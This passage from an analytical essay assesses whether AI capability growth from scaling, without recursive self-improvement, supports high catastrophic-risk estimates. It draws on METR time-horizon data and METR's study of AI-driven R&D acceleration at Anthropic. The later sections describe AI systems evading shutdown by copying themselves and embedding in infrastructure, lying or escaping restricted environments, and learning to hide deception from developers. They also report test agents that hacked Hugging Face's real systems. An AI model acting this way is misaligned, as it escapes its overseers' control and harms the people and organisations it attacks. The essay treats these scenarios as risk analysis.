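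The 2029 and 2033 dates already look too late. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, AI would reach a one-month horizon before 2028 even at the old seven-month doubling time. The slowdown matters for horizons of a year or more.

Compute growth will probably slow because of its cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year. If one training run cost $1 billion, one three years later would cost $43 billion, and one six years later about $1.8 trillion, some 6% of annual US output. Once spending levels off, compute will grow only as chips improve, by 49% a year instead of fivefold. By Whitfill and colleagues' formula, the horizon would then keep growing, but its doubling time would roughly quadruple, from 3.6 months to 15 or from seven months to 29.

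Epoch AI made the best-known case that scaling can last until 2030. In a 2024 analysis, it estimated the largest training run that each physical input would permit by then. Electricity was the tightest limit, at about $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations, or 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4. A single site would need one to five gigawatts, and a large nuclear reactor produces one. Chip production would allow about $9 \times 10^{29}$ operations. Data was the hardest input to judge, because nobody knew how much images and video could add once developers had used up the text on the web. The analysis shows that runs at the power limit are feasible, but they would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and it does not show that anyone will pay for them. It assumed that compute would grow fourfold a year. At the fivefold rate Epoch AI now reports, the largest runs would reach the power limit around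 the end of 2028.

Companies may also choose not to scale up training compute. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still got a more capable model. This weakens forecasts that extrapolate capabilities from training compute, but it is also evidence that the capability trend can continue when one input stops growing, provided that developers find another to increase.

If inputs keep growing until the end of 2028, a 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would double four more times at the old rate, to about four working months. At the latest rate, it would double nearly eight times, to more than four working years.

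### Has reinforcement learning run its course?

In October 2025 Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning, the input developers turned to after pre-training, was already close to exhausted. On OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so it takes 10,000 times the training compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. A chart for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, fits this pattern.

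Ord then converted these gains into generations of models. He counted a generation as a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute, roughly the step between successive models up to GPT-4. Earlier estimates suggest that matching the gain from one generation through inference takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten for the same gain, so it would take about a million times as much compute.

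Developers could make one increase of that size because they started from almost nothing. By Ord's rough figures, reinforcement learning added about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models and perhaps 10% by o3. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From that point, ten times more reinforcement learning raises total training compute from two units to eleven, a 5.5-fold increase, and each further tenfold rise multiplies the total by nearly ten. Ord estimates that after another millionfold rise, a single training run would use five years of the world's electricity.

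That leaves inference scaling, which Ord believes produced most of the gains from reasoning models. He also argues that part of the growth in METR's horizons came from spending more per task. Recent spending is consistent with this. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, 62% more than in September. At that pace the daily figure would pass $700,000 within a year, so the growth will have to slow soon. On the NanoGPT speedrun, METR calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which human labour buys more progress than the AI does. According to The Decoder, it ranged from $0 to $3,300 for the six models tested.

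The evidence since Ord wrote fits poorly with his timing. A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. In November 2026 the reported rate was still tenfold. This doesn't refute Ord, because more expensive inference or AI help with research could have kept the trend going. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR as confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If AI assistance did, the extra growth doesn't support the scaling reply.

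Ord's numbers are also rough, and his figure of a million could be wrong by a large factor because it multiplies several approximations. OpenAI removed the values from the compute axes of the o1 chart, the test was a single mathematics competition, and Ord acknowledges that he couldn't check whether other companies' models scale the same way. But even a thousandfold increase would be expensive, so his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number.

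Some of his readers reply that effective compute would keep growing even if budgets stayed flat. With methods three times more efficient each year and hardware 1.4 times better, it would rise tenfold every 1.6 years. This assumes that algorithmic progress continues at the same speed when spending on experiments stops growing. Whitfill and colleagues deny this, and in their model most of the threefold gain would disappear along with the growth in compute.

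Another reply is that people could have made Ord's argument in 2023, when enlarging pre-training began to yield smaller gains, and they would have failed to anticipate reasoning models. Developers have found a new method each time the old one slowed. That is a fair reason not to be confident in a plateau, but it rests on only one or two cases, and it makes the continuation premise depend on the next discovery rather than on a known process. Another suggestion is that developers could run a model at great expense, collect its best answers and train the next model on them. That might work well, but AI systems would then be producing the material that improves AI systems, which comes close to the recursive self-improvement that the scaling reply is supposed to do without.

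### How earlier forecasts fared

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a widely read forecast of when AI could transform the economy. She estimated how many operations it would take to train such an AI, using biology to set the range. A human brain performs around $10^{24}$ operations over childhood and youth, and the brains of all animals over evolutionary history performed around $10^{41}$. She spread her probabilities across this range, then projected how fast spending would grow and how fast chips and algorithms would improve. Her median date was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022.

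Her projection of algorithmic progress was much too low. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, a gain of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5 times a year. Over five years, her rates compound to a gain of three to six times and theirs to more than 500, so by their estimate she was off by a factor of about 100 on one of her three inputs. Sceptics are right that this shows such forecasts are unreliable, and scaling advocates are right that the mistake made her too cautious. The width of her range is a more serious problem, because it spans seventeen factors of ten and a hundredfold error is only two.

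Forecasts based on the time horizon have also mostly been too slow. METR's original paper included what it called a naive extrapolation, which started from o1's 39 minutes, assumed a doubling time of 218 days, and reached a one-month horizon in autumn 2029, 4.8 years after o1's release. It gives about five hours for September 2026, an eighth of the figure METR has since reported. In January 2026 Cotra, by then more inclined to believe fast trends, forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under about 40 hours. Within two months, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 made this forecast look too conservative, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The figure METR has since reported, about a working week, is at the top of her range.

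Others overestimated progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that its fast-takeoff forecast had AI completing software tasks that take people months by late 2026, and tasks that take more than a year by the end of 2027. METR's measure of task length has reached about a week. Naam adds that the scenario overstates the length of real research tasks more than a hundredfold.

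These misses amount to one to three doublings over a year or two on METR's scale. Errors of that size move the forecast date by months when the target is two doublings away, but they are much more serious when it is ten or more doublings away.

### How much is data and how much is prior belief?

Longer-range forecasts depend on whether the doubling time is changing. The AI Futures Project's model uses a "doubling difficulty growth factor" to set how much harder each doubling is than the last. Thomas Kwa warns that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder, an AI that can take over programming work at an AI company, from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on its value. A member of the project replied that the range is even wider, because the model also allows slower-than-exponential growth. He said that plain exponential growth gave 2035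 with his own settings.

A simplified version shows why the effect is so large. If the first doubling takes time $T$ and each later one takes $d$ times as long as the one before, $n$ doublings take

$$T\,\frac{1 - d^{\,n}}{1 - d}$$

| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold rise, starting from a 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|
| 10% shorter ($d = 0.9$) | 1.9 years |
| the same ($d = 1$) | 3 years |
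| 10% longer ($d = 1.1$) | 4.8 years |

In the first case the horizon becomes infinite after exactly three years, because the doublings shrink so quickly that their total length is finite. The best argument for expecting this is that an AI as general as a person could do tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. The arguments for longer doublings are that new ideas get harder to find and inputs are limited. Neither side's arguments come from the measured trend, and a 10% difference between successive doublings would be hard to detect in measurements as noisy as METR's.

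The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He notes that small changes in the assumed acceleration shift the dates dramatically. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as now expecting that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Both were responding to evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, so an argument based on scaling without recursive self-improvement can't rely on their dates.

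Without recursive self-improvement, a forecaster has to decide how strongly a trend's past predicts its future. One rule, from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, assumes that we are observing the trend at a random point in its lifetime. A trend that has lasted $N$ doublings then has a chance of $N/(N+n)$ of lasting at least $n$ more. METR's time horizon has doubled about 16 times since GPT-2, so the rule gives an 89% chance of the two doublings needed to reach a month of work, 74% for a year and 62% for a thousandfold rise. Someone who takes the input limits seriously would roughly accept the 89% but cut the 62% heavily, because there may be room for only four to eight doublings before compute growth slows. Someone impressed by the arrival of reasoning models might raise the 62%.

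For the next two doublings, the forecast rests mostly on the measurements, and a critic who expects the trend to stop that soon needs a specific reason. Beyond about eight doublings, it rests almost entirely on prior beliefs about new methods and the price of compute, and Thorstad can reasonably ask for more evidence than an extrapolated trend. The scaling reply could need a forecast at either end of that range, because its advocates haven't said how long a horizon would be dangerous.

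## Was the growth free of AI improving AI?

The no-loop premise is that recent growth did not come from AI improving AI. Evidence about how the research was done supports this premise fairly well up to mid-2025 and counts against it from October 2025 onwards. A chart of time horizons can't test the premise, because it would look the same whether people or AI systems did the research.

### The years up to mid-2025

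In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into the company's software by May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The amount of code each engineer added per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting lines for an engineer to paste in.

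A share that small can't have sped up research much. If AI writes 4% of the code and coding is half of an engineer's job, AI saves at most 2% of the working day. The real saving may have been larger, because engineers also asked chatbots questions and had them look for bugs, which the 4% doesn't include. But it would need to be many times larger to explain a time horizon that was more than tripling each year.

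METR measured the effect of AI help directly in the first half of 2025. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects, and each picked tasks of an hour or two from their own to-do list. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and a random draw then decided whether they could use it. The study's abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, reports results for 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

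The developers had worked on these projects for five years on average, so they already knew most of what an assistant could tell them, and none of the tasks was AI research. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI slowed research at AI companies. But the models it tested were among the best available near the end of the period, and it is hard to see how earlier, weaker models could have driven progress. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that they could hand at most a fifth of their work entirely to AI, mostly the tedious part.

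AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, before AI was doing much of the work of improving AI. Epoch AI found the acceleration on three of its four measures, and it coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and inference compute. Both are forms of scaling, so the acceleration is consistent with the premise that the growth came without AI improving AI.

### Does training on AI output count as a loop?

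Model-written training data is a harder case. Developers were already training language models partly on text written by other models, and using models to grade answers. If better models write better training text, that meets the definition of recursive self-improvement, so the premise that even the earlier growth happened without it is, taken literally, false.

A weaker version of the premise may still hold, that AI contributed too little to account for much of the growth. There is some reason to believe this, because a model that imitates another model's answers can at best match it. To build a better model, developers need a way to pick out answers that are better than the original model's average, such as tests that code must pass or problems with known solutions. In these years, people mostly wrote the tests and chose the problems.

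Some of the better data that Ho credits with gains in algorithmic efficiency came from models, so part of what looks like scaling between 2023 and 2025 could be a weak loop of AI improving AI. Nobody has measured how much slower progress would have been without model-written data.

### METR's study of Anthropic

When METR repeated its trial with newer models, some developers declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use AI. One told METR (2026) that they avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them twenty. This removed the tasks where AI helped most from the sample. In its February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that the newer models did speed developers up, probably by more than the raw data showed, but that the method had become unreliable.

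METR then examined a company from the inside. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They saw internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and the test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen people. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version.

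Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

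The estimate depends on how METR calculates it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to tests less than its rivals do.

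METR is confident that the speed-up wasn't caused by faster growth in training compute, the first explanation a scaling advocate would suggest. Other explanations remain, such as more staff or more compute for experiments. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

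AI mostly assisted human researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that research was going faster because people were using AI, and that AI contributed little entirely on its own. According to Bot Mutiny, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though researchers saw "signs of life".

METR's NanoGPT speedrun experiment gives the same impression, since even the best model, working alone, was better value than human labour only up to a budget of $3,300. Yet METR credits AI with most of a doubling in Anthropic's overall pace. The two findings are compatible if Anthropic's gain comes from giving AI many tasks that people specify and can check, while people still decide what is worth trying. Anthropic's staff also used newer models than those in the speedrun.

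### Can anyone outside check it?

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) objects that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

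Few critics have disputed the estimate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepts it, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump when Anthropic released its Mythos model, with no other change of pace. The acceleration is clear only when METR adds unreleased Anthropic models, which outsiders can't test. An earlier estimate without the newest of these models was 1.7.

Two facts make it less likely that METR was biased toward its finding. According to Mowshowitz, its team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anthropic had also said publicly in August that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. METR read a private version of that statement too, and said that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development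 amid slowdown calls, research group says*. One possible source of bias is that a member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this, and a colleague reviewed that person's work.

The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good, because it comes from test scores and even the lowest of METR's figures is above one. People outside Anthropic have much weaker evidence that AI caused it, because the reasons behind the 80% figure are mostly secret.

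### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress would require AI to speed up researchers far more than twofold. She now works at METR but took no part in the study. Training compute didn't grow any faster than before, so algorithmic efficiency has to account for the whole increase. If the two had been contributing equally to progress, efficiency would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra is unsure of the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it, so she uses a range of two to three.

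Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so that progress rises with the square root of each. To find improvements two to three times as fast with the same compute, a company would then need four to nine times as much labour. Because the easy ideas are found first, it would need still more after several months at the higher pace, and she roughly estimates ten times as much.

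Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. Cotra finds the agreement striking. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual gains don't produce an equal gain for the company. The developers in the 2025 trial couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

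METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate the effect of AI coding tools without relying on self-reports. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) assumed the extra code was as good as the old and applied standard economic models. In all of them, coding tools alone more than doubled researchers' output. Kwa says others at METR disagree.

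The answer depends on how far code can substitute for the rest of a researcher's work. Suppose coding was half the job and the other half could not go any faster. Researchers could then use at most twice as much code, so if they produced eight times as much, most of it would be wasted. One reader who replied to Kwa suggests something in between, at least for product development. In that reader's account, engineers now test many more ideas because code takes so little effort to produce, and they find good ones about as often as before.

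### When the feedback would run away

The growth equation for research without a loop can be adapted to research that AI does itself. Keep $A$ for the efficiency of AI methods and $\beta$ for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Add $\sigma$, the returns to research effort, so that doubling the effort multiplies the pace of discovery by $2^{\sigma}$. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that methods twice as efficient get twice as much research labour out of those chips. Research labour is then proportional to $A$, and the growth rate of $A$ is

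$$g = \theta A^{\sigma - \beta}$$

where $\theta$ is a constant. Each improvement supplies more research labour, which raises the growth rate through $\sigma$, and makes the next idea harder to find, which lowers it through $\beta$. If $\sigma$ is larger, growth keeps accelerating. Efficiency then follows

$$A(t) = A_0\left(1 - (\sigma - \beta)\,g_0 t\right)^{-1/(\sigma - \beta)}$$

and becomes infinite at the time $1/((\sigma-\beta)g_0)$, where $g_0$ is the growth rate at the start. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, $\beta$ at 0.25 and efficiency growing tenfold a year at first, that takes 21 months. If $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are equal, growth is exponential. If $\beta$ is larger, growth slows down, although it never stops.

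Thorstad's evidence of diminishing returns shows that ideas get harder to find ($\beta > 0$), but that is true in all three cases, so it can't settle which one holds. To rule out runaway growth, he would have to show that $\beta$ is larger than $\sigma$.

The past record gives a rough estimate of $\beta$. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and compute count equally, $\sigma$ is one half. While people did the research, efficiency grew steadily because labour and compute rose just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. This implies that $\beta$ is half the sum of the growth rates of labour and compute, divided by the growth rate of efficiency. Runaway growth then requires that efficiency was growing faster than that sum.

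Suppose that compute for experiments grew fivefold a year, like training compute, and that companies doubled their research staff every year. Efficiency would then have to grow more than tenfold a year. The estimates of how fast it did grow fall on both sides of that line:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Ratio of $\sigma$ to $\beta$ | If AI did all the research on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
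| 2 times (low end of Ho's range) | 0.3 | growth slows |
| 3.5 times (Whitfill and colleagues) | 0.5 | growth slows |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 1.0 | growth stays exponential |
| 50 times (high end of Ho's range) | 1.7 | growth runs away |

The doubling of staff is an assumption, and slower staff growth would lower the threshold. But the main uncertainty is the efficiency figure, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself. METR's estimate two months later doesn't contradict that, because feedback can double the pace of research without being strong enough to sustain itself.

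In these equations, improvements also take effect instantly, but in practice a company has to train a new model before the model can help. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this delay the generation time. Growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the delay shrinks towards zero, but it can still be faster than exponential. If the growth rate doubled every year, for example, progress would accelerate without limit but still be finite on any date.

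Compute for experiments may be a bigger obstacle. Cotra's square-root rule implies that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the rule assumes, extra labour soon adds little. In one standard formula, the pace of discovery is the harmonic mean of labour and compute. With compute fixed, ten times the labour then makes discovery 1.8 times as fast, and unlimited labour only makes it twice as fast. If efficiency had been contributing half of all progress, AI labour could make total progress at most 1.5 times as fast, so a doubling that came mostly from AI, as METR believes happened at Anthropic, would be impossible.

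If METR's result is right, it is evidence against a bottleneck that severe. METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times during the study and says it isn't confident.

Even if $\beta$ is larger than $\sigma$, AI help speeds up research for a while. If AI suddenly quadruples research labour and then gets no better, the square-root rule implies that methods improve twice as fast at first. But new ideas also get harder to find faster, so the pace drifts back to its old level. The faster pace lasts only if AI keeps making researchers more productive. On the growth rates assumed for the table, the productivity multiple has to be 4 at the beginning, about 13 after six months and 40 after a year. Anthropic's staff reported a multiple that doubled to twelve in a few months,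 which is roughly on that path. Whether that growth continues depends on models that don't exist yet.

Cotra thinks it will probably continue, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her argument that researchers must already be working much faster is reasonable if METR's estimate is right. The extrapolation is much less secure, because it assumes that further gains will keep outpacing the difficulty of finding new ideas, and the table shows how little anyone knows about that.

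### What remains of the no-loop premise

Growth from 2019 to mid-2025 was largely free of AI improving AI, with model-written training data as the main exception. Advocates of the scaling reply can use that growth to show how fast AI improves when people do nearly all the research.

The trend since October 2025 reflects both growing inputs and AI's help with research, so an argument based on scaling alone has to remove the effect of AI's help. METR's guess allows a rough correction. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would run at about 1.2 times its old rate. Applied to the whole field, this would lengthen the latest doubling time for time horizons from 3.6 months to six. Starting from a horizon of one working week in September 2026, models would reach a one-month horizon in autumn 2027 instead of spring 2027, and a one-year horizon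 in mid-2029 instead of spring 2028. The correction assumes that other companies resemble Anthropic, but METR didn't study whether they do.

This makes little difference to the nearer date, which is about six months later. It matters more for the second date, and more still for anything beyond it. An advocate whose argument needs systems far more capable than today's can't simply extend the latest trend and say that the argument doesn't depend on AI improving AI.

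But the new evidence does not establish the singularity hypothesis either. The hypothesis requires a growth rate that keeps rising, and METR has measured one rise, at one company, over one year. The weak singularity hypothesis describes this kind of progress.

The scaling reply may not need the strict no-loop premise. It is meant to support a high probability of catastrophe if the singularity hypothesis is false, and the hypothesis would still be false if AI only doubled the speed of research. An advocate could therefore count AI's help with research as one more input and still defend the argument. But the continuation premise would then depend partly on $\sigma$ and $\beta$, so the advocate could no longer say that the argument avoids disputes about how AI improves AI.

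## Is fast growth enough to support a catastrophic risk estimate?

An AI system that can do a month of an engineer's work isn't dangerous for that reason alone. Scaling advocates who defend the danger premise without an intelligence explosion still have to clear Thorstad's hurdles of dominance, ability and urgency. Evidence of fast growth helps a good deal with urgency but much less with dominance and ability, the two that a high risk estimate depends on.

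### Would there be time to respond?

Bostrom's case for a single dominant project depends on the shape of his growth curve. If a rival follows that curve one month behind the leader, the leader is 12% ahead when it has doubled its starting intelligence, and about 40 times as intelligent as the rival when it reaches a thousand times its starting level. Under exponential growth, the ratio between them would stay constant. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company that stays six months ahead always has 3.2 times its rival's horizon. At the older doubling time of seven months, the ratio is 1.8.

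Steady growth doesn't turn a small lead into control of the world. A company could still widen its lead by cornering the supply of chips or keeping a discovery secret. It could also use its AI to do the research, but then the argument depends on recursive self-improvement. Even a lead that stayed at a fixed ratio might be enough if some ability, such as getting past every rival's security, arrived all at once.

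Whether governments and the public would have time to intervene is a separate question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the optimistic view from interviews, articles and books. On this view, before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, create a fully automated economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. They could intervene at each step and so prevent the catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and would therefore have reason to keep them alive. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether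 people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. Such a system would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion. It could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons facilities, keep copies of itself in many places, and embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that switching it off would hurt everyone. They take the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build it, more seriously, but doubt that people would recognise a dangerous system in time or agree to stop. New abilities are hard to predict, and tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause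 in 2023, no leading company joined.

A scaling advocate can use only some of these objections. The case against the late checkpoints assumes abilities that the advocate hasn't shown AI will have. A system that can't run its own power supply and can hide only from careless administrators can probably be switched off. But the worries about recognition and agreement don't depend on superintelligence, and fast growth makes both worse. If horizons double every 3.6 months and a safety test takes a year to design, run and argue over, the models it covers will have about a tenth of the horizon of the newest ones by the time it is finished.

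Accidents may provide some warning. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, expects weaker systems to misbehave where people can catch them, for example by lying or trying to get out of a restricted environment. He thinks it would be overoptimistic to rely on these "warning shots". Fixing the behaviour may not fix its cause, since a system penalised for lying may only learn to avoid lies that developers can detect. More capable systems can also better predict what people will notice, so the warnings might stop while the problem remains. And some developers will continue anyway, for profit or because they fear falling behind. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, but the problem was still getting worse more than thirty years later.

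He also gives counterexamples in which countries limited a technology. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and countries have largely avoided human cloning. After a frightening AI failure, governments might similarly ban whole classes of AI systems.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fits both expectations. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face's real systems. People noticed, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents. But Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

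### Catastrophe without a single winner

A catastrophic risk estimate also doesn't have to assume that one AI system will dominate. For Carlsmith, the danger is that nearly all humans permanently lose power, whether to one AI or to many competing ones. He points out that no single person or institution rules the world, yet humans still control what happens to chimpanzees.

Carlsmith thinks the human position would be tenuous if basically all of the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways and also drove most scientific and economic growth. One rogue system among many obedient ones would face opposition from the rest. So anyone who bases a catastrophic risk estimate on fast growth also needs a reason to expect many systems to fail together.

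Suppose ten companies each have a 40% chance of building a system that seeks power in this way. If the chances are independent, at least one company will almost certainly do so (99%), but the chance that all ten do is only about one in ten thousand. If they all rely on the same training method, and it either works for everyone or fails for everyone, the chance that all ten fail is 40%. Progress from scaling gives some reason to expect the second case, since the leading developers enlarge similar models with similar methods. Carlsmith also notes that the difficulty of the technical problem is one reason failures would be correlated.

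The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a slower route, which she calls accumulative existential risk. AI-driven manipulation, surveillance, security failures and economic disruption gradually weaken institutions, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. Swoboda and colleagues report that some commentators similarly expect today's problems to worsen into a slow-moving disaster. This route doesn't require an AI system that is dominant or smarter than people. It also depends less on growth, because much of the harm would come from how widely people use AI. But societies have recovered from terrible damage, and slow harms give people time to notice them, so advocates have to explain why the collapse would be permanent.

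The word "disempowerment" raises the same difficulty. Adam Bales's *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, discussed in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), distinguishes three meanings of the word and argues that many forms of disempowerment would fall well short of an existential catastrophe. For instance, people might let AI systems make most economic decisions but keep the ability to take back control.

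### What systems built by scaling can do

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. By 2026 the best models could carry out long stretches of it on their own. The simulation doesn't show how they would fare against a well-defended company whose staff were looking for them, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could get into a real company's network. The growth evidence covers these hacking abilities best, because a program can check whether an attack has worked.

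Biology worries many people more, because a pathogen keeps spreading without further effort from its maker. Researchers ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory biology, some with help from mid-2025 AI models. They found no significant difference between the groups on the main outcome. That is evidence against a very large effect, but a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate one. If the groups were the same size and 10% of people succeeded without AI, AI would have had to raise the success rate to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The models were also more than a year older than those of late 2026.

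Swoboda and colleagues cite work by Fabio Urbina and his co-authors, who repurposed a system for designing medicines to propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them potentially deadlier than any known. But the system was a specialised tool, so the result isn't evidence about scaling language models, and somebody would still have had to make the substances.

Hacking a network falls far short of causing an existential catastrophe. The network's owner can disconnect it, restore the data and change the passwords. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to keep its access while defenders searched for it, gather enough money and computers to operate at scale, act in the physical world, and survive a coordinated attempt to remove it everywhere. Carlsmith discusses many of these requirements, and his list contains nearly as many constraints as powers. Hacking skill matters only relative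 to the defences of the time, and defenders will have AI too. New weapons can require laboratories, workers and experiments, which are hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual may still lose to a well-equipped organisation.

Some of these constraints could weaken. Automated factories and laboratories would be much easier for an AI to take over than ones that need human workers, so the spread of robots, which METR's chart doesn't measure, could matter as much as the next doubling of the time horizon.

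Causing a pandemic takes less of this apparatus, so a small improvement in biological skill could matter more than a large one in hacking. But even a pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would probably leave survivors able to rebuild, so it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad named pandemics as the risk that longtermists exaggerate most after AI. Present evidence supports the claim that scaled systems can help cause serious harm, and that the harm is likely to grow, but it doesn't yet include a worked-out path from those abilities to the permanent defeat of humanity.

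### What growth adds to urgency

Thorstad doubted that the problem was urgent because today's safety methods might not suit later kinds of AI, and because later generations would know more and have more money. Evidence of fast growth weakens both reasons, even if the trend is only partly reliable. Suppose someone thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that systems as capable as people at most computer work will arrive within five years. By that estimate, there is a one-in-three chance that leaving the problem to a later generation means leaving it until after those systems arrive.

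Whether progress comes from scaling also affects how relevant today's research will be. If it does, the systems of 2030 will be developed from those of 2026, and methods for overseeing today's models have a fair chance of working on them. They may not, since reasoning models changed how developers train AI within a couple of years. The research may also come too late, because work that takes ten years can't help with a danger that arrives in two.

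A small probability of catastrophe may be enough to justify action. In the interview, Thorstad objects that concern about AI has drawn charitable money away from saving lives at about $5,000 each. A billion dollars spent that way saves about 200,000 people. Counting only people alive today, the same billion spent on AI safety would save as many on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by about one in 40,000. Whether it would do so depends on what the money buys, and the evidence of fast growth doesn't show that.

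### Putting growth into Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith offers a good test of how far growth can move a risk estimate, because he wrote out his premises, gave each one a number and didn't assume an intelligence explosion. His premises concern the years up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Feasibility: building powerful AI agents becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
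| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
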